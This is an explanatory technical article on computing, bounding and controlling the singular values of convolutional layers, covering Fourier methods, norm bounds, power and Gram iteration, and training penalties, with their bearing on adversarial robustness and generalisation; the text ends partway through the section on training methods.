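# Controlling the Singular Values of Convolutional Networks: Effects on Robustness and Generalisation

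## What are the singular values of a convolutional layer, and why would anyone control them?

A convolutional neural network is a program, used mainly on images, that passes its input through a stack of layers and outputs a score for each possible answer. Most of the computation happens in convolutional layers. Each one slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across its input and computes a weighted sum at every position. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. A network trained this way can classify new photographs very accurately and still change its answer when someone makes a change to a photograph that is too small to see.

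The singular values of a layer measure how much it can enlarge the difference between two inputs. A stack of layers can enlarge that difference many times over. Since 2013, researchers have proposed keeping the singular values small or close to one, in the hope that networks will train more smoothly, make fewer mistakes on new data and resist deliberate tampering with their inputs.

### A convolution as a matrix

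An image with $n$ by $n$ positions and $m$ channels has $m$ numbers at each position (the channels are red, green and blue at the input, and there are often hundreds deeper in the network). Stacking all these numbers in one column gives the vector $\mathrm{vec}(X)$. Every output of a convolution is a fixed weighted sum of input numbers plus a constant, the bias. The bias cancels when we subtract the outputs for two images, so it doesn't affect the distance between those outputs. Without the bias, the layer is a linear map, and Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, write it as a matrix acting on the flattened image: $\mathrm{vec}(Y) = M\,\mathrm{vec}(X)$.

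For a layer with 32 by 32 positions and 64 channels in and out, the matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns. That is over four billion entries, but a 3-by-3 kernel has only 36,864 weights. All the rows for one output channel contain the same 576 weights in shifted positions, with zeros elsewhere. Where the kernel extends past the edge of the image, practical layers usually pad the image with zeros. Sedghi and colleagues instead wrap the kernel round to the opposite edge, an approximation that makes the matrix easier to analyse.

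A two-pixel image is enough to show what singular values are. Let each output be twice its own pixel plus the other pixel, which is a wrap-around convolution with the kernel (2, 1):

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Brighten both pixels equally, and both outputs change by three times as much. Brighten one and darken the other by the same amount, and the outputs change exactly as much as the inputs did. The two directions of change are perpendicular, they stay perpendicular after the map, and any other change is a mixture of them, so it grows by a factor between 1 and 3. The numbers 3 and 1 are the singular values of $A$: the factors by which a linear map stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest of them is the spectral norm,

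$$\|A\|_2 = \max_{x \neq 0} \frac{\|Ax\|_2}{\|x\|_2},$$

where $\|x\|_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length.

The spectral norm of a convolution is often confused with that of the reshaped kernel, a small matrix of the kernel's weights whose norm is easier to compute. In the two-pixel example, the reshaped kernel is the single row (2 1). Its spectral norm is $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24, although the convolution can stretch an image by 3. Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* that the two differ because the reshaped kernel describes what happens to one window of the image, and the windows overlap. In the 64-channel layer above, the reshaped kernel has 64 singular values and the convolution has 65,536. Several early methods controlled the reshaped kernel because decomposing the convolution's full matrix took too much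 computation, until Sedghi and colleagues obtained the convolution's singular values through a Fourier transform.

Networks also contain steps that are not linear, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The counterpart of the spectral norm for an arbitrary function $f$ is its Lipschitz constant, the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

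The Lipschitz constant of a linear map is its spectral norm. For a network, the global constant, which covers all pairs of inputs, can differ from a local constant, which covers only inputs near a given one. For example, when a ReLU follows the two-pixel convolution, the local constant around the input (1, 1) is 3, because both outputs are positive and the ReLU changes nothing. Around (1, −1) the second output is negative and the ReLU removes it, which leaves the row (2 1) and a local constant of $\sqrt{5}$. Around (−1, −1) both outputs are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero, so the local constant is 0. The global constant is the largest of these, 3.

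How easily someone can fool a network on a particular photograph depends on the local Lipschitz constant near that photograph, whereas layer norms bound the global one. The gap between the two also appears beyond toy examples. In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) derived local bounds tighter than the global ones for several networks, and their method scales to AlexNet and VGG-16, two large image classifiers of the 2010s.

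### From one layer to a whole network

Suppose one layer can stretch a difference by at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$. Together they can stretch it by at most $L_1 L_2$. For a chain of $K$ layers,

$$L(f_K \circ \cdots \circ f_1) \le L(f_K) \times \cdots \times L(f_1).$$

This product rule is why layers are studied one at a time. The product includes the spectral norm of each convolution and a constant for each step between convolutions. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) works out these constants. A ReLU contributes 1. The paper also gives 1 for max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small window, but in Euclidean distance this holds only if the windows do not overlap. Otherwise one pixel can be the maximum of several windows, and a change to it counts several times.

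The bound can grow quickly with depth. Twenty layers of norm 2 give a bound of about a million, while layers of norm 1 give a bound of 1, meaning no stretch at all. The true stretch can be smaller than the bound. If a second convolution with kernel (2, −1) follows the two-pixel one, the product rule gives a bound of 9, but the true factor is 3 because the second layer stretches most in the direction the first stretches least.

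Two common components complicate this calculation. One is batch normalisation, which *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced to speed up training. It rescales each channel to zero mean and unit variance over the current batch of images, then multiplies it by a learned factor $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift. After training, the mean and variance are fixed, so the layer multiplies each channel by $\gamma/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and adds a constant shift. *MaxGain* (2018) points out that this multiplication is a linear map with a diagonal matrix, so it has an operator norm. A convolution of spectral norm 1 followed by a batch normalisation whose largest multiplier is 5 may stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of up to 5, so controlling the convolutions alone does not limit how much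 the network can stretch differences.

The other component is the skip connection, which adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, $y = F(x) + x$. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it in this form because very deep plain networks, which lack skip connections, trained badly. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, a plain network of 34 layers had a higher error rate than one of 18 (28.5% against 27.9%). Adding skip connections reduced the 34-layer error to 25.0%. Gouk and colleagues derive that the Lipschitz constant of such a block is at most 1 plus the product of the constants inside it, so holding every convolution to norm 1 doesn't guarantee that the whole network's constant is at most 1. For sixteen blocks whose inner layers all have norm 1, the bound is $2^{16}$, or 65,536.

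### Errors, attacks and guarantees

A classifier picks the class with the highest score. The margin of an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative when the network is wrong. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes, so a large margin and a small constant together mean that an input has to change a good deal before the predicted class does. Neither is much use alone, because halving all the scores halves both the constant and every margin without making the network more robust.

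The generalisation gap is a network's error on new data minus its error on the training data. A network with 1% training error and 6% test error has a gap of five percentage points. Much of the theory concerns the gap, but users care about test error, and a method can shrink the gap simply by raising the training error.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that the network gets wrong. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) formalises the search for one as finding the input with the highest loss, the penalty that training reduces, within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. Finding the true maximum is generally too hard, so practical attacks increase the loss over a few steps and may miss the maximum.

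This gives two measures of robustness. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack of stated size. It is an upper estimate of the share that stays correct under every perturbation up to that size, because a stronger attack may succeed. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the answer. It is a lower estimate, because a prediction may be stable even if no one can prove it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in bounds, uses "robust accuracy" for the true share, which lies between the two estimates. In most experimental work, and in the results discussed below, the term means accuracy under a particular attack.

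We can interpret these figures only if we know the size of the perturbation and how it was measured. The two most common measures are Euclidean distance and the maximum norm, or $\ell_\infty$. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number.

Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, here running from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. A perturbation with a Euclidean size of 36/255, about 0.14, can move one number by 36 steps or all of them by about two thirds of a step each. A perturbation limited to a largest change of 8/255 per pixel can move every number by 8 steps, for a Euclidean size of about 1.74, twelve times as large. Spectral norms concern Euclidean distance, so a guarantee against Euclidean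 perturbations may be of little use against those limited only by their largest change per pixel. The mismatch grows with the number of pixels.

### Where the idea came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and looked for an explanation in the network's layers. They applied the product rule to AlexNet. Their bounds on the norms were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutions, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, which allows an input change of Euclidean length 0.001 to shift the scores by up to about 790.

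Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small bound would rule out adversarial examples within some distance, but a large bound does not show that they exist, since the real stretch may be far smaller. They suggested penalising the layer norms during training. Cisse and colleagues later remarked that the 2013 paper had no algorithm or experiment for this idea, and no clear answer for convolutional layers.

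Cisse and colleagues tried to supply both with Parseval networks. Their training procedure keeps the weight matrices nearly orthogonal, so that no hidden layer stretches its input. If the network has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ and the loss changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit change in the scores, then a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can raise the expected loss by at most $\lambda\Lambda\epsilon$. This bound is too loose to be useful when $\Lambda$ is near 790,000, but it is somewhat informative when $\Lambda$ is near 1.

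Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, also focused on the spectral norm, but their aim was to reduce errors on ordinary new images. They hypothesised that a network very sensitive to small changes in its input performs worse on data outside its training set. Adversarial training, which trains on inputs perturbed to maximise the loss, reduces sensitivity around the training images. They reasoned that penalising spectral norms would reduce it everywhere, including around test images.

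The best-known version was developed for generative adversarial networks rather than classifiers. In these networks, a generator learns to produce images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. If the discriminator becomes perfect, its output no longer varies with small changes to the images, so the generator cannot learn from it. In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) stabilised training by dividing each of the discriminator's weight matrices by its estimated spectral norm. For convolutions they used the reshaped kernel as the matrix, so the bound of 1 they derive for the discriminator does not strictly hold for the convolutional networks they trained.

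By 2018, people were controlling singular values to stabilise gradients, lower test error and resist attacks, and Sedghi and colleagues cite all three reasons. Training sends a correction signal backwards through the layers, and the singular values limit how much each layer can magnify or shrink it. If they are all close to 1, the signal neither explodes nor dies out, whereas capping only the largest one just prevents the explosion. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) still states that networks with smaller constants should be more robust, and it cites work connecting the constants to generalisation. Gradient stability mostly matters for getting a network to train, and the following sections leave it aside. They examine whether controlling singular values lowers test error and whether it protects a network from attack. The experimental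 results on both questions are much more mixed than the argument for controlling singular values would suggest.

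## How are the singular values computed or bounded?

Sedghi and colleagues used the Fourier transform to split the matrix of a wrap-around convolution into many small matrices, whose singular values together make up all the singular values of the layer. Other methods only estimate or bound the largest singular value, which takes less time and can also work for layers that pad with zeros.

### Circulant matrices and the Fourier transform

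Take a signal of four numbers in place of an image, with one channel and the filter (1, 1, 1), so that each output is the sum of a number and its two neighbours. With wrap-around, the first and last numbers are neighbours too, and the matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Matrices with this pattern are called circulant. All circulant matrices of the same size have the same eigenvectors, which are the directions that a matrix only rescales. These eigenvectors are waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the length of the signal. For a signal of length $n$, the wave of frequency $u$ has the entries $1, \omega^{u}, \omega^{2u}, \ldots$, where $\omega = e^{2\pi i/n}$.

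Waves come out of a convolution unchanged in shape because moving a wave along by one place multiplies all its entries by the same number, $\omega^u$. A convolution adds up shifted copies of its input, each multiplied by a filter weight $K_p$, where $p$ is the size of the shift. Its output for the wave of frequency $u$ is therefore the same wave multiplied by

$$\lambda_u = \sum_p K_p\,\omega^{up},$$

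which is the Fourier transform of the filter at that frequency. The waves are perpendicular to one another, so the singular values are the absolute values $|\lambda_u|$.

For the filter (1, 1, 1), the shifts are −1, 0 and 1, and the sum is $1 + 2\cos(2\pi u/4)$. At the four frequencies this equals 3, 1, −1 and 1, so the singular values are 3, 1, 1 and 1. The largest belongs to frequency 0, the constant signal, and the filter turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (3, 3, 3, 3). The filter (1, 0, −1) subtracts the right neighbour from the left one, and its singular values are 2, 2, 0 and 0. It turns a constant signal into zeros and doubles the length of (1, 0, −1, 0).

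In both examples, frequencies 1 and 3 have the same singular value because, with real weights, $\lambda_{n-u}$ is the complex conjugate of $\lambda_u$. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses such pairs to show that, for a family of convolutional layers with wrap-around padding, all but at most two singular values have duplicates. Such a layer therefore cannot have an arbitrary set of singular values. The extreme case is a 1-by-1 kernel with a single channel, which multiplies every number by the same weight, so all its singular values are equal.

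### Several channels

An image needs two-dimensional waves, one for each pair of frequencies $(u, v)$, and there are $n^2$ of them. A layer with $m$ channels in and out also has a separate $k$-by-$k$ kernel for every pair of input and output channels. Each of these kernels has its own circulant matrix, but all of them share the same waves. A wave in the input channels therefore affects only the same wave in the output channels. At each frequency the whole layer comes down to an $m$-by-$m$ matrix $P^{(u,v)}$, whose entry in row $c$ and column $d$ is the Fourier transform, at that frequency, of the kernel from input channel $d$ to output channel $c$. The theorem of Sedghi and colleagues collects the singular values of all these matrices:

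$$\sigma(M) = \bigcup_{u,v} \sigma\!\left(P^{(u,v)}\right).$$

Suppose a layer has two input channels of length 4 and one output channel, and that it applies (1, 1, 1) to the first input, (1, 0, −1) to the second, and adds the results. At frequency 0 the small matrix is the row (3, 0), with singular value 3. At frequencies 1 and 3 its entries have absolute values 1 and 2, so the singular value is $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24. At frequency 2 it is (−1, 0), with singular value 1. The layer's spectral norm is therefore 3, the same as for the first filter alone, because the two filters respond most strongly to different frequencies.

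In NumPy, the standard numerical library for the Python language, the calculation takes two lines:

```
P = np.fft.fft2(K, (n, n), axes=(0, 1))
s = np.linalg.svd(P, compute_uv=False)
```

The first line pads the kernel with zeros to the size of the image and takes the Fourier transform over its two spatial dimensions. The second finds the singular values of the $n^2$ small matrices. The two lines take on the order of $n^2m^2(m + \log n)$ operations, compared with $n^6m^3$ for decomposing the full matrix. With 32 by 32 positions and 64 channels, this is about a million times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors, but still about eight times as many as applying a layer with a 3-by-3 kernel to one image.

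Sedghi and colleagues used this method to examine a ResNet that Google had already trained. Most of its layers had at least 10,000 singular values of 1 or more, and the layers with the largest norms were nearest the input. A method of this kind is needed to see or change the whole set of singular values, and researchers are still working to make it faster. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) replaces the fast Fourier transform with local Fourier analysis and also computes the singular vectors, the perpendicular directions that correspond to the singular values.

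The decomposition by frequency is also useful in proofs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) applies it to layers with random Gaussian weights. At each frequency, the singular values lie within a fixed interval with probability at least $1 - 0.01/|G|$, where $|G|$ is the number of positions. There are as many frequencies as positions, so the singular values at all frequencies lie within the interval with probability at least 0.99.

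### How far off the reshaped kernel is

With one input channel and one output channel, the reshaped kernel's norm is the Euclidean length of the filter. For the filter (1, 1, 1), this is $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, while the norm of the convolution is 3. For (1, 0, −1), it is about 1.41, while the norm of the convolution is 2. The reshaped kernel's norm never exceeds the convolution's norm, as long as the kernel fits inside the image. This is because the reshaped kernel's rows, with zeros added, are rows of the convolution's full matrix, and removing rows from a matrix cannot raise its spectral norm.

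Trained networks show errors of a similar size. In *Fantastic Four*, Singla and Feizi (2019) measured the layers of a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with skip connections, after training on ImageNet. Their figures imply a reshaped norm of 4.13 for the first layer, which has a 7-by-7 kernel, while the convolution's norm is 15.92 if the kernel moves one pixel at a time. In the sixteen layers with 3-by-3 kernels, the convolution's norm is between 1.6 and 2.7 times the reshaped one. Multiplied together, the sixteen reshaped norms understate the product of the convolutions' norms by a factor of roughly 500,000, so a robustness guarantee calculated from them could be false.

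### Bounds that do not depend on the image size

Multiplying the spectral norm of the reshaped kernel by $k$ gives a valid upper bound. Each small matrix $P^{(u,v)}$ is a sum of $k^2$ terms, one for each position in the kernel. Each term is an $m$-by-$m$ slice of the weights multiplied by a complex number of absolute value 1. This sum equals the product of the reshaped kernel and a tall matrix that stacks $k^2$ identity matrices, each multiplied by the corresponding complex number. The tall matrix has spectral norm $k$, so the norm of each $P^{(u,v)}$ is at most $k$ times that of the reshaped kernel.

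For a one-dimensional filter with three weights, the factor is $\sqrt{3}$. The bound for (1, 1, 1) is 3, which is exact, and the bound for (1, 0, −1) is 2.45, above the true value of 2.

Singla and Feizi noticed that the argument works equally well for three other ways of arranging the weights in a matrix. The usual reshaping, $T$, has one row per output channel and puts everything else in the columns. Another, $U$, has one column per input channel and puts everything else in the rows. In the remaining two, $R$ and $S$, one spatial dimension of the kernel goes with the output channels and the other with the input channels. All four contain the same numbers but generally have different norms, and the smallest gives the best bound:

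$$\|M\|_2 \le k\,\min\left(\|R\|_2, \|S\|_2, \|T\|_2, \|U\|_2\right).$$

In the two-channel example above, the usual arrangement puts all six weights in one row with norm $\sqrt{5}$, which gives a bound of 3.87. Using one column per input channel gives a matrix with norm $\sqrt{3}$ and a bound of 3, which is the true value.

This bound doesn't depend on the image size $n$, so computing it takes the same time for small and large images. On a graphics processor, Singla and Feizi computed it in about 0.033 seconds for a 3-by-3 layer of ResNet-18, while the Fourier method took 3 to 16 seconds. Their bound was at most about 1.55 times the exact norm in the 3-by-3 layers and 1.8 times in the network's first layer. It gets looser as kernels grow. For random kernels with 64 input and 64 output channels, it was 1.38 times the exact value at 2 by 2 and 2.55 times at 7 by 7.

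Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, obtained a tighter bound by leaving the kernel in its original shape. A kernel has four indices: output channel, input channel, row and column. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest value anyone can get by multiplying it from both sides by vectors of length one. The tensor norm extends this to four vectors:

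$$\|K\|_\sigma = \max \Big| \sum_{c,d,p,q} K_{cdpq}\, a_c\, b_d\, y_p\, z_q \Big|,$$

where the maximum runs over all complex vectors $a$, $b$, $y$ and $z$ of length one. Grishina and colleagues prove that it brackets the spectral norm of the convolution from both sides:

$$\|K\|_\sigma \le \|M\|_2 \le k\,\|K\|_\sigma.$$

The proof of the upper bound again starts from the matrix at a single frequency. The complex number for each kernel position is a factor for its row times a factor for its column, so the row factors and column factors form two vectors, each with norm $\sqrt{k}$. Scaling both vectors to norm one takes out a factor of $k$ and leaves one of the sums over which the tensor norm takes its maximum, so this sum cannot exceed the tensor norm. The lower bound holds because the tensor norm is never larger than the norm of any reshaping of the kernel, and the usual reshaped kernel never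 has a larger norm than the convolution. The first of these facts also means that the new bound is never worse than that of Singla and Feizi.

In practice, the tensor bound is often much tighter than the minimum of the four reshapings. For random kernels at stride 1, Grishina and colleagues found that the tensor bound exceeded the true norm by 1% to 13%, while the minimum of the four reshapings was 1.6 to 2.6 times the true norm. The advantage was smaller on a trained ResNet-18. The tensor bound was within 25% of the true norm in most of its 3-by-3 layers and 43% above it in the worst, and in several layers the two bounds were close. Users have to bound trained kernels, so the results for random kernels overstate the gain.

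### Iterating from below and from above

These bounds still require computing the norm of a smaller matrix or of a tensor, usually by power iteration. This method starts from a random vector, multiplies it by the matrix and then by its transpose, rescales it to length one, and repeats. Each round enlarges the vector's component along the most stretched direction more than the rest, so the vector turns towards that direction. The estimated norm is the factor by which the matrix stretches the current vector.

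Power iteration on the matrix $C$ above, starting from (1, 0, 0, 0), estimates the spectral norm as 1.73 at first, 2.95 after one round and 2.999 after two. The estimates approach the true value, 3, from below. They can never exceed it, because the spectral norm is the largest factor by which $C$ stretches any vector, and each estimate is the factor for one particular vector. Convergence is fast here because the second singular value is only a third of the first. When the two are close, it can take thousands of rounds.

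Power iteration can be run on a convolution without writing out its full matrix. Multiplying by the matrix is the same as running the convolution, and multiplying by its transpose is the same as running the transposed convolution, which deep-learning software already provides. Ryu and colleagues proposed this version of power iteration in 2019. It works with zero padding, but each round takes about as much computation as running the layer forwards and backwards on one image.

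Power iteration estimates a norm from below, so it is unreliable as a guarantee, and so are bounds that use it internally. In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) calculated Singla and Feizi's bound for one layer of ResNet-18 and got 2.03, below the reference norm of 2.05. The theorem behind the bound is correct, but after 50 rounds of power iteration the estimate of the reshaped matrix's norm was still too low.

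The tensor norm has the same problem, but slightly worse. Its algorithm optimizes one of four vectors at a time while holding the other three fixed. It can stop at a local maximum, so Grishina and colleagues recommend running it from several starting points when no good initial guess is available. The vectors must also be complex. Grishina and colleagues construct a real kernel for which real vectors give a supposed upper bound of 4, although the norm of the convolution is 8 on a 4-by-4 image.

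Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues developed to avoid this problem, approaches the norm from above. It replaces a matrix $G$ by $G^*G$, where $G^*$ is the conjugate transpose, and then does the same to the result, again and again. Each step squares all the singular values, so the largest soon outweighs the others. The method then takes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. A suitable root undoes the squaring. If $G^{(1)}$ is the original matrix and $G^{(t)}$ the matrix after $t-1$ steps, then

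$$\left\|G^{(t)}\right\|_F^{\,2^{1-t}} = \Big(\sum_i \sigma_i^{\,2^t}\Big)^{1/2^t} \ge \sigma_1 .$$

The estimate is never too small because the sum contains the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ and the other terms only add to it. For the matrix $C$, the successive estimates are 3.46, 3.03 and 3.0002. For a convolution, Delattre and colleagues first take the Fourier transform, then apply the iteration to all the small matrices in parallel and keep the largest result.

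Gram iteration converged in fewer than 15 steps on random 2,000 by 1,000 matrices, while power iteration sometimes took 5,000. Each Gram step takes more computation than a power step because it multiplies two whole matrices, but Gram iteration was still faster at equal precision. It took 0.039 seconds for all the convolutions of ResNet-18, compared with 0.71 seconds for power iteration on the convolution and 185 seconds for the exact Fourier method.

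In the same experiment, Delattre and colleagues measured how errors in single layers build up. They multiplied the layer bounds of ResNet-18 to get a bound for the whole network and compared it with the result of 100 rounds of power iteration. The bound was 1.47 times this reference value with Gram iteration and 88 times with the four reshapings. An average overestimate of only about 25% in each of the 20 convolutions is enough to produce the factor of 88. A faster but looser formula by Araujo and colleagues (2021) gave a bound about 30 billion times the reference value.

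A method's speed in a one-off calculation is a poor guide to its speed in training. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so power iteration can start from the previous step's vectors and needs only one round to update them. Gram iteration starts from scratch at every step. Grishina and colleagues report that an epoch, one pass through the training images, took 141.0 seconds for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 143.6 seconds with the tensor bound, while Gram iteration ran out of memory. Delattre and colleagues did train a ResNet-18 with Gram iteration on images of the same size, so the memory limit depends on the hardware and the implementation. Gram iteration lengthened their epochs from 11.4 to 31.9 seconds.

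### Zero padding and strides

Padding with zeros instead of wrapping round changes the singular values. For the filter (1, 1, 1) on four numbers, zero padding removes the two corner 1s from $C$, and the spectral norm falls from 3 to 2.62. Each end number now has only one neighbour, so the filter no longer multiplies a constant signal by 3 at the ends. This matters less on a longer signal, and with 32 numbers the norm is 2.99.

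The published figures for ResNet-18 follow the same pattern. For the first 3-by-3 layer, whose input is large, Singla and Feizi report an exact norm of 6.01 and Grishina and colleagues report 5.99. For the last layer, whose input is only 7 by 7 positions, they report 7.48 and 6.80 respectively. The difference is probably because Singla and Feizi assume wrap-around.

Zero padding doesn't always lower the norm. The filter (1, −1) on three numbers has norm 1.73 with wrap-around and 1.80 with zero padding. This filter stretches rapidly alternating signals most, and three numbers in a loop can't alternate perfectly. So the exact wrap-around norm isn't a safe upper bound for a zero-padded layer of the same size. But a zero-padded convolution is part of a wrap-around convolution on a larger image with a border of zeros, so a bound that holds for wrap-around at every image size also covers zero padding.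 The bounds from reshaping and from the tensor norm both meet this condition.

*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) adapts Gram iteration in two ways. The first multiplies the wrap-around result by a correction factor, which approaches 1 as the image grows. The second needs no Fourier transform, because it convolves the kernel with itself at each step and sums the absolute values of the resulting weights. The kernel nearly doubles in width each time, from 3 to 5 to 9 to 17, which uses a lot of memory. The second bound depends only on the kernel, so it ignores the edges of a small image. For the kernel (1, 1, 1), it is 3 at every length, including length 4, where the true norm is 2.62. In tests on random 3-by-3 kernels and 32-by-32 images, this second bound was the most accurate of the methods compared, while power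 iteration was still below the true norm after 100 rounds.

Many networks also use strides greater than 1. A layer with stride 2 moves its kernel two pixels at a time and computes only every second output in each direction. This removes rows from the matrix, which can lower the norm but not raise it. The first layer of ResNet-18 would have norm 15.92 at stride 1, but it uses stride 2, for which Grishina and colleagues give a norm of 8.2.

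Senderovich and colleagues extended the exact Fourier method to strides by treating the pixels that the kernel skips over as extra channels. With stride 2 and the filter (1, 1, 1) on four numbers, the odd-numbered entries form one channel of length 2 and the even-numbered entries form another. Each output adds one odd-numbered entry to both even-numbered ones. The small matrix is (1, 2) at frequency 0 and (1, 0) at frequency 1, so the singular values are 2.24 and 1.

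Grishina and colleagues use the same rearrangement for their bound. The rearrangement reduces the constant factor for a 3-by-3 kernel from 3 to 2, but the bound is less accurate than at stride 1. For the first layer of ResNet-18, their bound is 14.91, which is 1.8 times the true value. The bound of Singla and Feizi, which does not account for strides, is 28.89.

Restricting the layer itself can also save time. Senderovich and colleagues write a convolution as three in a row: a 1-by-1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, a $k$-by-$k$ convolution on the reduced channels, and a 1-by-1 convolution that restores the original number. If the two 1-by-1 convolutions have orthogonal weight matrices, the whole layer has the same nonzero singular values as the middle convolution, and any of the methods above can find them with less computation. However, the restricted layer can no longer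 represent every convolution.

The table compares the main methods for a layer with $n$ by $n$ positions, $m$ input and $m$ output channels, a $k$-by-$k$ kernel, and stride 1. It also includes PowerQR, a 2023 method for finding exact singular values under zero padding, which Grishina and colleagues tested alongside their own. Computational complexities omit constant factors and are given per iteration for iterative methods.

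| Method | Result | Padding | Cost | Usable in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposing the full matrix | All singular values, exact | Any | $n^6m^3$ | No |
| Fourier method of Sedghi and colleagues | All singular values, exact | Wrap-around | $n^2m^2(m+\log n)$ | Only at intervals |
| PowerQR | Singular values, exact once converged | Zero | $n^2m^2k^2$ | Only at intervals |
| Norm of the reshaped kernel | Too small by a factor of up to $k$ | Makes no difference | $m^2k^2$ | Yes, at almost no extra cost |
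| Power iteration on the convolution | Spectral norm, approached from below | Zero | $n^2m^2k^2$ | Yes, but slow |
| Four reshapings of Singla and Feizi | Upper bound, at most $k$ times too large | Any | $m^2k^2$ | Yes, at little extra cost |
| Tensor norm of Grishina and colleagues | Upper bound, never looser than the four reshapings | Any | $m^2k^2$ | Yes, at little extra cost |
| Gram iteration of Delattre and colleagues | Upper bound that converges to the spectral norm | Wrap-around; zero with a correction | $n^2m^2(m+\log n)$ | Yes, but slower and with high memory use |

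## How are they controlled during training?

Ordinary training steps reduce the loss without limiting the singular values. To keep them small, a method can add a term to the loss, correct the layer after the step, or use a layer that cannot exceed the limit whatever its weights. A penalty and division use only the largest singular value, clipping lowers every singular value above a threshold, and orthogonal convolutions hold all of them at one. The two-pixel matrix $A$ from the beginning, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and singular values 3 and 1, illustrates most of the differences between these methods.

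### Penalising the largest singular value

Yoshida and Miyato add the squared spectral norm of every layer to the loss:

$$\text{loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell} \sigma_1(W^\ell)^2 .$$

The gradient of one such term, without the factor $\lambda$, is $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, where $v_1$ is the unit input vector that the layer stretches most and $u_1$ is the direction of the resulting output. One round of power iteration per training step was enough to track $\sigma_1$, $u_1$ and $v_1$.

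For $A$, this gradient has 1.5 in every entry. Subtracting a tenth of it leaves the rows (1.85, 0.85) and (0.85, 1.85), with singular values 2.7 and 1, so only the largest has changed. Weight decay, the standard penalty on the sum of squared weights, subtracts a tenth of $A$ itself, which shrinks both singular values, to 2.7 and 0.9. Yoshida and Miyato prefer their penalty because a layer that shrinks its input in all directions may lose information that the network needs.

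For convolutions, the penalty applies to the reshaped kernel. If the layer has only one output channel, the reshaped kernel is a single row with one singular value, and the penalty is the same as weight decay. With many output channels the two differ, but the penalty acts on the most stretched pattern within one window, which may not be the most stretched pattern in the whole image.

The penalty takes very little computation but doesn't guarantee any particular norm. The weights settle where the penalty and the rest of the loss balance, so users choose $\lambda$ (0.01 in the original experiments) and then see what norms result. Gouk and colleagues object that the penalty adds up the layers' contributions, while the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant multiplies their norms. For example, the squared norms of two layers sum to 10 if the norms are 1 and 3, but to 8 if both norms are 2.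 The penalty therefore favours the second pair, even though its norms have a larger product (4 rather than 3).

### Division

Miyato and colleagues set the norm directly. The optimiser adjusts a weight matrix $W$, but the network computes with

$$\bar{W} = \frac{W}{\sigma_1(W)},$$

so each layer has norm 1 at every step, even if training would have made it smaller. The gradient has to pass through the division. If $G$ is the gradient with respect to $\bar{W}$, the gradient with respect to $W$ is

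$$\frac{1}{\sigma_1(W)}\left(G - \langle G, \bar{W}\rangle\, u_1 v_1^\top\right),$$

where $\langle G, \bar{W}\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Miyato and colleagues read the second term as a penalty on the most stretched direction, with a strength that adapts to the data.

Gouk and colleagues leave the network's computation as it is and correct the weights after each step:

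$$W \leftarrow \frac{W}{\max\left(1,\ \|W\|/\lambda\right)} .$$

This has no effect on a layer whose norm is at most $\lambda$. A chain of $d$ layers then has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\lambda^d$, provided that the steps between them don't increase distances. Gouk and colleagues apply the same rule to the multipliers of batch normalisation, which could otherwise undo its effect. The rule also works with other norms. For the maximum norm, the norm of a convolution is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any output channel, which can be computed without iteration.

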